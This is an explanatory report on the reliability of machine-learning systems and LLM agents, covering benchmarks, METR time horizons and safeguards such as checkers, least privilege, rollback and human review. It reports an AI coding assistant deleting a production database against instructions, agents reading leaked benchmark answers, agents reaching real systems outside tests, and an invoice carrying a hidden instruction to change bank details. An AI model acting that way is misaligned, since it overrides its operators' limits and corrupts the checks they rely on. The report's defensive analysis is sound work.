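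The system can often also reduce its uncertainty before it decides. The National Academies committee describes a car that cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead. The car can slow down, move closer and, at night, turn up its headlights. If the object still looks unfamiliar and seems able to move, the car should give it a very wide margin.

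## How reliable are language models and the agents built on them?

A language model may answer a question correctly once and incorrectly the next time, so passing a test once is weak evidence that it will pass again. The problem is worse for agents, because a task may take dozens of steps and any of them can go wrong. Most published scores for agents are averages, which don't show how the failures are spread.

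### Why the same request gives different results

The software that runs a language model normally draws each token at random, using the model's probabilities. The temperature setting, the same $T$ that corrects a classifier's confidence, controls how random the draw is. At a temperature of zero, the software always takes the most probable token, so the same request should produce the same text, though in practice the text can still differ.

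A language model's output can vary even at temperature zero because of rounding. Computers store numbers to a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum depends on the order of the additions. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A supplier's servers process many customers' requests together, and the order of the additions can change with the number of requests and the scheduling of work on the chip. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) attributes the variation at temperature zero to effects of this kind.

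Rounding differences rarely matter unless two tokens are almost tied. Then rounding determines which one the model picks, and the rest of its text builds on that choice. An agent may search for a different phrase, read different web pages and reach a different answer. Users often can't set the temperature of reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer.

### How errors accumulate over many steps

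If an agent gets each step right with probability $p$, and all $n$ steps must be right, it completes the task with probability $p^n$. At 99% per step, it has a 37% chance of completing a 100-step task, a 50% chance of completing a 69-step task, and an 80% chance of completing a 22-step task. To complete 99% of 100-step tasks, it would have to make no more than about one error per 10,000 steps.

The formula assumes that errors are independent and that the agent never recovers from one. Agents often recover, for example by reading an error message and trying again. An agent that repairs nine out of ten of its errors performs as if it were right 99.9% of the time, which raises the 37% to 90%. Errors can also cause more errors, as when an agent misreads a customer's request and bases the rest of its work on the mistake. The formula is therefore a rough guide to how demanding long tasks are, but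 it predicts a particular agent's performance poorly.

Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together, as separately written versions of a program can, so engineers cannot simply multiply the agents' reliabilities. In some hierarchies of agents, unauthorised actions also became more common as agents delegated work through more levels, even where they completed more tasks.

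### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Researchers summarise repeated attempts in two ways. For a task on which an agent succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ independent tries is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k,$$

and the chance of success in all $k$ is

$$\text{pass}^\wedge k = p^k.$$

A benchmark's overall score is the average over its tasks. Two agents with the same average success rate can have very different results, as this example with eight runs of each task shows.

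| | Scattered failures | Fixed failures |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 90% on every task | 100% on nine tasks in ten, 0% on the tenth |
| Average success | 90% | 90% |
| At least one success in eight | almost 100% | 90% |
| Success in all eight | 43% | 90% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.64 | 1 |

Rabanser and colleagues define outcome consistency as the average over tasks of $(2\hat p-1)^2$, where $\hat p$ is the share of a task's runs that succeeded. A task scores 1 when its runs all succeed or all fail, and 0 when half succeed and half fail. If the success rate is 90% on every task, outcome consistency is $(1.8-1)^2 = 0.64$.

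Suppose two agents each fail one customer in ten. One always fails on the same kind of request, so a team can identify that kind, send it to a person and rely on the agent for the rest. The other's failures are scattered across every kind of request, so the team can't fully rely on it for any of them. Scattered failures are preferable, though, for a programmer who can run eight attempts and keep the one that passes the tests.

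AI agents fail at some tasks on every run and at others only on some runs. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, usually runs each task six times. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each run had independently had a 50% chance of success, GPT-5 would have succeeded in all six runs on fewer than 2% of these tasks.

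### What Rabanser and colleagues tested

The study by Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University is the broadest attempt covered here to measure agents' reliability separately from their accuracy. They drew four dimensions of reliability from practice in aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries.

| Dimension | Test | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Run each task five times | Whether outcomes, actions and costs match between runs |
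| Robustness | Reword the instructions, inject faults and change data formats | Accuracy after each change divided by normal accuracy, capped at 1 |
| Predictability | Ask the agent afterwards how confident it is, from 0 to 100 | Squared difference between confidence and result |
| Safety | Have GPT-4o search the record of each run for broken rules | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how much harm that could do |

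The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA contains 165 questions that require web browsing, files and several steps of reasoning. In τ-bench, the agent serves simulated airline customers and changes their bookings in a database. The researchers used only the 26 airline tasks that an earlier team had verified.

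For each task, GPT-4o wrote five versions of the instruction in the style of a hurried user, with typos and abbreviations. One question became "population of capital of the country w/ eiffel tower?" The injected faults included timeouts, server errors and garbled responses. The format changes renamed fields or turned 14:00 into 2:00 PM.

The overall reliability score averages the first three dimensions. The researchers report safety separately because an average would hide an agent's catastrophic behavior if it occurred only 1% of the time.

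The consistency formula in their first preprint overestimated the variation between runs, so a task scored zero unless its runs all succeeded or all failed. An agent that succeeded in four runs out of five therefore scored the same as one that succeeded about half the time. Under the corrected formula, four out of five scores 0.36. The corrected score describes only the five runs observed and tends to be a little above the long-run value. For example, an agent with an even chance of success on every task would average 0.2 over five runs, although its long-run value is 0.

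### What improved and what barely did

Accuracy rose much more than reliability over the 24 months of releases. In Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which accompanies the study, accuracy ranges from 17% to 80%, while overall reliability ranges from 0.69 to 0.87. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. The final version of the study added four models from 2026. All were clearly more accurate than earlier ones, but GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors on GAIA.

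Newer models, especially Anthropic's, produced confidence estimates closer to their actual success rates. They also broke fewer rules. The best agents on the leaderboard had no violations in 99% of tasks, compared with 67% for the worst. Wrong charges and refunds were still the most common violations in the airline tasks.

Consistency improved little. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action in each run but in a different order, and the amount of computation they used varied widely, particularly on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest this is because a larger model can solve a problem in more ways, so its runs differ more.

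The most accurate agent on the leaderboard has an outcome consistency of 0.85. It would get that score if one run in five ended differently on slightly under a quarter of tasks, and all runs ended the same way on each of the others. If its failures were spread evenly over all tasks, it would score only about 0.5. Most of its failures therefore seem to occur on particular tasks, which is better for a team than the researchers' description of consistency as low suggests. The least accurate agent scores 0.80, mainly because it fails the same tasks every time.

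Agents also remain poor at identifying which tasks they have failed. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but stagnated on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse. The most accurate agent has a discrimination of 0.54, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. Its predictability score is 0.81, but it could have scored about 0.84 by reporting 80% confidence every time. A team could not use such an agent's stated confidence to decide which results to check.

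Robustness to faults and format changes was high, but robustness to reworded instructions varied. Rewording lowered performance more on GAIA, where a misreading can lead an agent to run a different search, than on τ-bench, where there are few valid actions to choose from. The fault test injects a fault into 20% of calls, but according to the published pseudocode, the test software then retries the call itself up to three times, so only about 2% of calls return an error to the agent. This may explain some of the near-perfect scores.

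Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge several limits. Their two benchmarks cover a small part of what agents do, and each agent ran in a single scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools. A language model judged the safety violations and may have made mistakes. Setting the temperature to zero may make agents look more reliable than they would be at the settings that give the best accuracy. With only 26 airline tasks, the standard error of an 80% accuracy is about 8 percentage points, so small differences between models on τ-bench could be due to chance.

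### Task length at 50% and 80% success

METR measures how long a task an agent can handle. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced its 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Length here means the time a human expert needs, and says nothing about how long the agent works. METR fits a curve such as

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}},$$

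where $t$ is the length of the task, $h$ is the 50% horizon and $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the length at which the same curve reaches 80%.

The length of a model's horizon depends heavily on the success rate chosen. Suppose $\beta = 1, so the odds of success halve whenever the task length doubles. A model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would then have an 80% horizon of four hours and a 99% horizon of just under ten minutes. METR publishes no 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

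The 50% horizon has grown quickly, from about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in early 2025 to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. But *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) points out that the confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from five to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks METR had. By May 2026, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had reached about 16 hours, and METR began to warn that its tasks could not reliably measure longer horizons.

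In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects that people can't infer anything about reliable performance from a 50% success rate, and notes that the 80% horizons are much shorter. He is right that people can't use the 50% horizon to judge whether to leave an agent unattended. METR replies in part that the 50% and 80% horizons have followed very similar trends, so it expects horizons at higher success rates to show the same growth.

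METR also warns against treating a time horizon as a measure of work in general. Its tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. The human completion times come from skilled people who are new to the task, like freelancers on their first day. Agents did worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when people judged the whole result than when automatic checks scored it.

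Even within these tasks, difficulty does not rise steadily with length. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed results for 26 models on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for the models barely rises between two and 30 minutes of human time. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for them than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Anyone who extends the trend line assumes that further doublings of task length will be about as hard as earlier ones.

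METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. In one test, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of them useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). This kind of unreliability differs from a random error in one step, and rerunning the task would probably not fix it.

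### How flawed tests distort the scores

Benchmarks can also contain errors. Of the 50 original airline tasks in τ-bench, 24 had problems such as a wrong answer key or an ambiguous instruction. When Rabanser and colleagues removed those tasks, accuracy rose significantly for all the agents they compared, and predictability and safety scores rose for almost all.

Errors in the answer key distort measurements of calibration because they can make a confident, correct agent look overconfident. Suppose an agent answers every question correctly and reports 95% confidence each time. If the key is wrong on one question in ten, the agent will score 90% and appear overconfident by five points, even though its confidence is actually five points too low.

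Consistency did not reliably improve on the corrected tasks. One likely reason is that a wrong answer key can raise outcome consistency. An agent that gives the right answer in every run of such a task fails every run, which counts as perfect consistency but lowers the score for success in all $k$ runs.

Errors in the test software can raise or lower scores. When the Princeton team audited its GAIA set-up, it found the correct answers in a directory that the agent could open. File paths also revealed the name of the benchmark, and in many cases agents had gone straight to online copies of the answers. A missing software package had made the agent fail every task that involved a spreadsheet. The team fixed these problems before it published the final results. Nobody could have found them from the scores alone, so an organisation that relies on a benchmark has to read some of the agent's runs.

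### Will more capable models become reliable anyway?

When a model's accuracy is below 100%, it may fail on the same tasks every time or on different tasks from run to run, and its average accuracy does not show which. Some people still argue that reliability needs no separate work, because a model that was always right would also be consistent and could truthfully claim 100% confidence. Rabanser and colleagues accept this argument for a perfect model but consider it irrelevant in practice, because current models are far from perfect and researchers keep making benchmarks harder.

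Their own leaderboard supports the objection more than this answer suggests, since the six most reliable agents are also the six most accurate. Part of that link comes from how reliability is scored. An agent that always reports full confidence gets a predictability score equal to its accuracy, so predictability, which makes up a third of the overall score, tends to rise with accuracy even if the agent cannot tell which of its answers are wrong. The link is weaker for consistency, and discrimination on GAIA did not improve with accuracy.

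It is unclear whether calibration and rule-following improved because models became more capable or because developers trained for them deliberately. Rabanser and colleagues suspect deliberate training but cannot confirm it, because the companies keep their methods private.

METR's trend suggests that as models improve, they become reliable at tasks of a fixed length some time after they can first complete them. Horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to early 2025, and Newsroom America gives a more recent figure of four months. At the faster rate, and using the curve from the earlier example, models would reach 80% success on a given task eight months after reaching 50%, and 99% more than two years after. A company could wait if its tasks stayed the same. Many companies will instead give agents longer tasks as soon as the agents succeed at them half the time, and so will keep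 working with unreliable agents.

The trend also may not apply to ordinary work. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the length of the internal research tasks that OpenAI's models complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations from METR's chart predict. His argument rests on a few months of data, mainly from one company, whose staff may have changed which tasks they gave to agents. It is still a reason not to base deployment plans on reliability that a model has not yet shown.

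### Two failures in commercial use

In July 2025, an AI coding assistant from Replit deleted a customer's live production database, despite instructions that forbade it and during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change anything. Replit's chief executive apologised.

Accuracy on coding tasks would not have revealed this risk. Unlike a permission the model cannot change, an instruction in a prompt influences what the model does but cannot block it. Rabanser and colleagues argue that their tests could have exposed the weakness before release by measuring the severity of the assistant's errors and checking whether it still obeyed the prohibition when the wording changed. Whether the tests would have done so depends on how often the failure occurs. Five runs of 26 tasks make 130 runs, and even if all were independent and free of violations, they would only rule out violation rates above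 about 2%. If the assistant deleted a database once in 1,000 sessions, 130 runs would most likely miss it.

In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to pay damages because its chatbot had misinformed a customer about reduced fares for travel to a funeral. The chatbot told him he could claim the discount within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling. He bought a full-price ticket, and the airline then refused the refund because its policy did not allow claims after travel. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity and that the customer should have checked elsewhere, but the tribunal rejected this defence.

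Repeating the customer's question might not have caught this error, because a chatbot can give every customer the same wrong policy. Someone has to compare its answers with the policy itself.

### When the supplier changes the model

Most organisations rent a language model from a supplier and access it over the internet. The supplier can replace or adjust the model without changing its name or anything else the customer can see. The customer's test results then describe a system it no longer runs, and it has no reason to repeat the tests because it doesn't know about the change.

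An agent's average success rate can stay the same while its failures become less predictable. Suppose an agent used to fail the same 10% of tasks every time, and now has an independent 10% chance of failing on each run of any task. Its average success rate is still 90%, but its chance of succeeding in all eight runs of a task falls from 90% to 43%. A team that sent the known problem tasks to a person would now find failures among the tasks it had considered safe.

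Comparing the outputs of the two versions works well for a scan-reading model but is less useful for a language model. Two runs of the same language model can differ, so the team first has to measure how often the old version's answers change between runs. It also needs a way to judge whether two differently worded answers are equivalent. The old version may also no longer be available. When METR (2026) re-estimated its horizons on a larger set of tasks, it covered only 14 of 33 models, partly because some of the others were no longer publicly available.

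A team can detect changes in a supplier's model by regularly running a fixed set of its own tasks, several times each, and keeping the results. Small changes take many runs to confirm. For an 80% chance of detecting a fall in success rate from 90% to 85% at the usual 5% significance level, the team needs nearly 700 independent tasks for each version. Reusing the same tasks reduces that number if mostly the same ones fail each time, because tasks that fail under both versions cancel out. If the contract required the supplier to announce changes, or to keep a named version available for a stated period, the team would at least know when to test.

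## What can the surrounding system and its users do about model errors?

A team can limit the harm from its model's errors by keeping the model away from inputs it handles badly, checking its outputs, restricting its actions, asking people to review its work and watching for signs that its performance is declining. Each of these safeguards can fail, and several can fail at once for the same reason.

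### Failure mode and effects analysis

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is a long-established way to decide which safeguards a system needs. Engineers list how each part of the system can fail, what would cause each failure, how to detect it and which safeguard applies. Pan and colleagues extend the method to failures outside any single component, such as an agent that skips a check or exceeds its authority.

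A company that uses a language model to read supplier invoices and an agent to schedule the payments might include these three rows in its analysis.

| Failure | Cause | Signal | Safeguard | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model reads the wrong number as the total | A supplier changes its invoice layout | More invoices disagree with their purchase orders | Software compares each total with the purchase order and sends mismatches to a clerk | Some invoices have no purchase order |
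| The model invents a missing account number | The scan cuts off the bottom of the page | The number does not appear in the scanned text | The agent can pay only accounts in the supplier register | The register is out of date |
| The agent tries to change a supplier's bank details | A fraudster hides an instruction in an invoice | The agent attempts to edit the register | The agent cannot edit the register, and a clerk phones the supplier about any change | The clerk calls the number printed on the fraudulent invoice |

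Pan and colleagues rank such rows by multiplying the probability of a failure by its average severity. If the model misreads one total in 100 and each mistake costs $20 to fix, the expected loss is $0.20 per invoice. If fraud succeeds on one invoice in 50,000 and costs $100,000, the expected loss is $2 per invoice, ten times as much. The second figure is much less certain, because the company would need about 150,000 invoices without a successful fraud to show, using the failure-free bound, that the rate is below one in 50,000.

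The method's main weakness is that it treats each row of the table separately. Two of the three safeguards rely on a clerk, and it may be the same clerk for both, working late at the end of the month.

### Restricting the operating domain

The company could accept only typed invoices in English from registered suppliers and send everything else to a person. The model then processes only inputs like those it was tested on. Restricting inputs is often the cheapest safeguard, but it requires a way to detect those outside the limits.

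The National Academies committee describes a driver-assistance system meant only for freeways in daylight and good weather. Satellite positioning can establish which road the car is on, but detecting fog or rain requires a camera and a learned component, and that component makes its own errors. To train it, engineers collect examples of every way they can think of that the car could leave these conditions, then choose how sensitive the detector should be.

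If 100 of 10,000 trips run into fog, a detector that detects 95 of them and raises a false alarm on 2% of the clear trips will miss five foggy trips and interrupt 198 clear ones. A more sensitive setting might detect 99 foggy trips but interrupt 10% of the clear ones, or 990. Interruptions annoy drivers, and some are hazardous, because a car that interrupts its trip on a freeway still needs somewhere safe to go. Where possible, engineers should define the domain by conditions that the system can check without a learned component, such as the road, the hour or the supplier's registration number.

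### Checkers and backup controllers

Checking an answer is often much easier than producing it. Reading an invoice takes a neural network, but an engineer can completely verify the one line of code that compares two totals.

A checker tests only the properties somebody wrote down. Pan and colleagues mention a report Deloitte Australia prepared for the government that contained apparent AI errors, including references to works that do not exist. A program that looked up each reference would have flagged those references, but it would have passed a real reference that does not support the claim attached to it.

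In a vehicle or a machine, the equivalent of a checker is a backup controller that takes over when the model is about to do something dangerous. A car travelling at speed $v$, with a reaction time of $t$ and a braking deceleration of $a$, needs a stopping distance of

$$d = v\,t + \frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

A car travelling at 20 metres per second, with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and a deceleration of 6 m/s², stops in 39 metres. If the backup controller starts to brake whenever an obstacle comes within 45 metres, the car stops in time whatever the neural network outputs. An engineer can prove this without knowing anything about the network.

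But the proof assumes that the car brakes as hard as expected and that the backup controller detects the obstacle. On a wet road with half the deceleration, the car needs 73 metres to stop, so the 45-metre rule acts too late. If the backup controller gets its distances from the same camera network as the main controller, neither will brake for a pedestrian the network misses. That is a good reason to give the backup a separate sensor, such as radar.

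Designers also have to decide whether the safeguard can replace the model's decision or only reject it. *Machine Learning for Scheduling Decision Systems* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reviews systems that combine learned models with conventional optimisation programs, for example to assign jobs to machines. In some, the model provides a starting schedule that the optimiser can overwrite completely. In others, the model fixes some of the assignments and the optimiser fills in the rest. In the second case, any guarantee from the optimiser covers only the choices the model left open. If the model assigns a job to the wrong machine, the optimiser can only find the best schedule that keeps that assignment.

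A checker that can only reject also needs a fallback that works in the time available. If it rejects the morning schedule two minutes before the shift starts, the factory may have no schedule. Liu and colleagues conclude that better performance alone does not justify giving a model more authority over what goes out.

### Why a second model helps less than it seems

Suppose two models each fail on 1% of cases. If they failed independently, both would fail on one case in 10,000. But models trained on similar data tend to find the same cases hard. Reliability engineers call the result a common-cause failure, and often model it by assuming that a share $\beta$ of each model's failures has a cause that affects all of them. With $k$ models that each fail with probability $p$,

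$$P(\text{all fail}) \approx \beta p + \big((1-\beta)\,p\big)^k.$$

Even a 10% share makes an enormous difference.

| Number of models | All fail, if independent | All fail, if 10% of failures are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 900 |
| 3 | 1 in a million | about 1 in 1,000 |
| 5 | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 1,000 |

The second model still helps considerably, but further models add almost nothing because they do not affect the shared causes. Getting below one in 1,000 requires removing some of those causes, for example by using different sensors or different training data.

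Agents built on the same language model also tend to fail together, as in the experiments by Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) that Pan and colleagues cite. A team can measure how often two models fail on the same cases in its own tasks. If each model gets 50 of 1,000 cases wrong and their errors are independent, the team should expect two or three joint failures. If it finds 20, the second model is right on only 60% of the cases the first gets wrong, rather than the 95% expected under independence. At very low failure rates, joint failures are too rare to observe, so this check stops working for the reason Butler and Finelli gave.

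Having one agent review another's work also has limited use when the reviewer has no new information. Pan and colleagues note that a stage like this only reprocesses what earlier stages passed on, and may lose details. For example, a reviewing agent can discover that an invoice summary left out the currency by checking the scanned page, but not by reading the summary alone.

Redundant models are more useful for detecting errors than for choosing an answer. If two models both misread an invoice total, they may well give different numbers, and the system can then send the invoice to a clerk. The danger is that both give the same wrong number, which comparing them can't detect.

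### Limiting what an agent can do

Pan and colleagues recommend writing an agent's instructions as carefully as those for a junior operator, but giving the agent no more authority than an untrusted account. The limits have to be enforced outside the model. Replit's assistant, for example, could not have deleted the production database with a read-only login. Giving a program only the access its task requires is called least privilege.

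Least privilege fails when an agent's real permissions are wider than the team believes. Pan and colleagues cite cybersecurity evaluations in which agents used an available network path to affect real systems outside the test. They recommend blocking all connections by default and allowing only listed destinations. Least privilege also cannot prevent an agent from misusing access it needs, so an agent that pays suppliers can still pay the wrong one.

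A team can therefore put a gate between the agent and the outside world. The gate might hold any payment above $5,000 until a clerk confirms it. When one agent delegates work to another, the gate should check each action against the original authorisation, because the limits can become less precise as the agents summarise them for each other. A fixed rule also misses harm spread across many small actions. Forty payments of $4,900, totalling $196,000, would all pass. To catch such harm, Pan and colleagues add a monitor that looks at the whole sequence of actions.

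Making actions reversible gives people time to find errors that other checks missed. If a bank sends the day's transfers at six in the evening, a clerk who notices a mistaken transfer at four can cancel it. An agent can draft an email instead of sending it, and instead of deleting files it can move them to a folder that the system empties after 30 days. Some actions can't be made reversible, such as sending a customer list to a stranger.

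### Returning to an earlier version

Rollback means restoring the previous version of a system when an update turns out badly. This can be hard because an update rarely changes only the model.

*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares two versions of a program that scores mammograms from 1 to 10. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, and the older one to 87.1%. For cancers that appeared between screenings, the two versions did about equally well (44.5% and 45.0%). A clinic that sends only top-scoring images to a second radiologist would change who gets a second reading whenever it updates the software. If it had adjusted its cut-off for the new version, restoring the old model without the old cut-off would create an untested combination. A team therefore has to save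 and restore the model, thresholds, prompts and data formats together.

Many teams first give a new version a small share of the work, so that a bad update does limited damage. This finds common faults quickly but rare ones slowly. If the company processes 1,000 invoices a day and the new version gets 5% of them, it takes about 60 days to have a 95% chance of encountering a fault that affects one invoice in 1,000. Rolling back a faulty version also does not recover payments it has already made.

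### Does human review catch the errors?

Most plans for handling a model's errors include a person who checks its output. The evidence on how well this works comes mainly from medicine and is mixed.

The Swedish MASAI trial is evidence in favour. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published its final results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The evidence against comes from *Automation Bias in Mammography*, an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues on wrong advice, and a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of colonoscopy, in which doctors examine the bowel for growths called adenomas that can turn into cancer.

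| | MASAI trial | Wrong-advice experiment | Colonoscopy study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Randomised trial of 105,934 women, comparing AI-supported reading with two radiologists and no AI | 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was wrong on 12 of the last 40 | 1,443 colonoscopies without AI at four Polish centres, in the three months before and after the centres introduced AI |
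| Result | Radiologists found 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without, with equal specificity (98.5%) | Correct ratings fell from 79.7% with right advice to 19.8% with wrong advice among inexperienced readers, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones | The share of examinations that found an adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4% |
| Main weakness | One country and one AI system | No patient's care depended on the ratings, and the AI erred far more often than real systems | The periods before and after may have differed in other ways |

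#### The MASAI trial

In the trial that Lång, Josefsson and colleagues report in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of examinations at each score. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. Radiologists first looked at the images without the software's marks and then, for scores of 8 and above, with them. Only radiologists with more than two years of experience could read alone. Difficult cases could go to a meeting of two radiologists. In the first 80,000 women, this arrangement reduced readings by 44%, from 83,231 to 46,345.

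The trial mainly tested whether cutting the second reading would let more cancers through, to appear later as interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings or within two years of the last one. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 with a 95% interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept an increase of up to 20%, so the result narrowly met that criterion. Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026) reports a 12% reduction, but the data are also compatible with an 18% increase.

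The gain in sensitivity is better supported, but it needs careful interpretation. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, reports detection rates for the whole trial of 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without. Sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the sum of that number and the number of interval cancers, so most of the gain comes from the extra cancers found. If some of these would never have caused harm, finding them would raise sensitivity without benefiting patients. The trial did not measure such overdiagnosis, or deaths. Sensitivity rose for invasive cancers but not for those still confined to where they began, which is somewhat reassuring.

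#### Wrong advice and missing advice

In the wrong-advice experiment, the first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Sánchez warns against applying the results directly to practice, because wrong advice in 12 of 40 cases is unusual. The results still help in judging review as a safeguard, since even very experienced readers gave the right rating on fewer than half of the cases where the advice was wrong. This tendency to accept a machine's answer is called automation bias. If a model errs on 5% of cases and its reviewers correct 45.5% of those errors, 2.7% of cases still go wrong.

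Experience protects people from AI errors more in some tasks than in others. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested nine readers on brain scans, some of which carried false AI marks. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of the falsely marked scans as normal without AI, but only 23% with it. Very experienced readers rated 63% as normal both times, though each of these figures comes from only 30 ratings.

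The absence of a warning can also mislead people. Sánchez describes a study of ten British breast-screening readers. On cancers that the AI had missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors. Its result matters for any system in which people look mainly at what the model flags, because the reviewer is there to find what the model misses.

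Reviewers can also judge a case correctly and then act on wrong advice. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation, trainee radiologists changed the treatment plan to match an erroneous AI estimate in 19.4% of the cases they had classified correctly. A form that records only the classification would not show these changes.

There is little evidence that training protects users from model errors. Sánchez reports a trial of 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who received suggestions with planted errors still reasoned less accurately than those who received unaltered ones. Because the trial included no untrained physicians, it can't show whether the course helped a little.

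#### Do doctors lose skill?

People who rely on a model may do worse when it is unavailable, which would make them a poor fallback. The colonoscopy study seemed to show this in doctors who had each performed more than 2,000 examinations.

Critics of the study offer other explanations. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani points out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the AI arrived, so the doctors may have been tired or rushed. He also doubts that doctors with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests that they may only have changed their habits. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the study did not report how long doctors spent examining the bowel, which strongly affects how much they find, and is concerned that the patients before and after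 differed. But one known difference should have raised the detection rate, because the later group contained more men, who have more adenomas.

The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists* reports a figure that fits the workload explanation better. When the doctors used AI, they found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, also below the 28.4% they found before AI was introduced. Something that lowered detection in all examinations, such as a fuller schedule, could explain both numbers. So could a loss of skill that the AI only partly made up for.

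*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, a later prospective trial, is more reassuring. It followed 13 doctors before, during and after a period with AI. The seven inexperienced doctors found polyps of at least 5 mm in 31.9% of examinations before, 39.5% during and 36.3% after. After adjustment for differences between patients, the before and after rates were about equal, so these doctors lost the improvement but did not become worse than they were at the start. Loss of skill remains a plausible risk, though the evidence for it is weak. A team that depends on people to take over from a model should periodically test them without it.

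#### What makes review work

MASAI used the model mainly to direct radiologists' attention. Radiologists looked at each image before seeing any marks, and could then re-examine the marked spots. Two radiologists read each examination in the riskiest tenth. The trial tested these measures together, so its results don't show which mattered most.

Sánchez suggests that the effort of checking is decisive. Verifying a diagnosis written in fluent prose takes nearly as much thought as making one. In a trial with 50 physicians, those with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on difficult written cases and those without it scored 74%, although GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians may have made the opposite error and rejected good advice, though this explanation is untested. *Developing, purchasing, implementing and monitoring AI tools in radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, calls this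 error algorithmic aversion.

Workload can also affect how much users benefit from a model. *Computer-Aided Colonoscopy Alert Fatigue and Its Effect on Adenoma Detection* analysed 1,700 colonoscopies in Montreal. With AI, doctors found adenomas in 49.9% of their first three examinations of the day but only 39.9% of later ones. Without AI, the rate stayed at about 40% all day. The benefit may have disappeared because the doctors stopped responding to the AI's alerts.

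Another arrangement keeps the human and machine judgements separate. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes an earlier study in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result, so it could not influence their first readings. Any mammogram that the AI scored above a set risk level went to a joint meeting, even if neither radiologist had flagged it, which made disagreements with the AI visible. This arrangement still requires two people to read every mammogram.

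The invoice company can adapt both designs. For a random sample of invoices, it can have the clerk type in the total before seeing the model's figure. It can also insert invoices with known errors and count how many the clerk finds, so that it measures the catch rate of review instead of assuming it.

### Monitoring the system in use

The error rate is the most direct thing to monitor, but the right answers needed to calculate it often arrive late. A supplier may take two months to complain about an underpayment, and the MASAI trial needed two years of follow-up to count interval cancers. Teams therefore also monitor the inputs, which they can see at once.

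An input drift test compares recent inputs with those from a reference period. Suppose that 5% of the company's 1,000 daily invoices normally have an unfamiliar layout. The daily share varies by chance, with a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points. The team must decide how far above 5% to set the alarm. This table shows the results of two choices, including the average time to detect a real rise to 6%.

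| Alarm if the daily share exceeds | False alarms from one such measure | False alarms from 20 such measures | Average time to notice a rise to 6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.4% (two standard errors) | one every six weeks | one every two days | 3 days |
| 7.1% (three standard errors) | one every two years | one every five weeks | 13 days |

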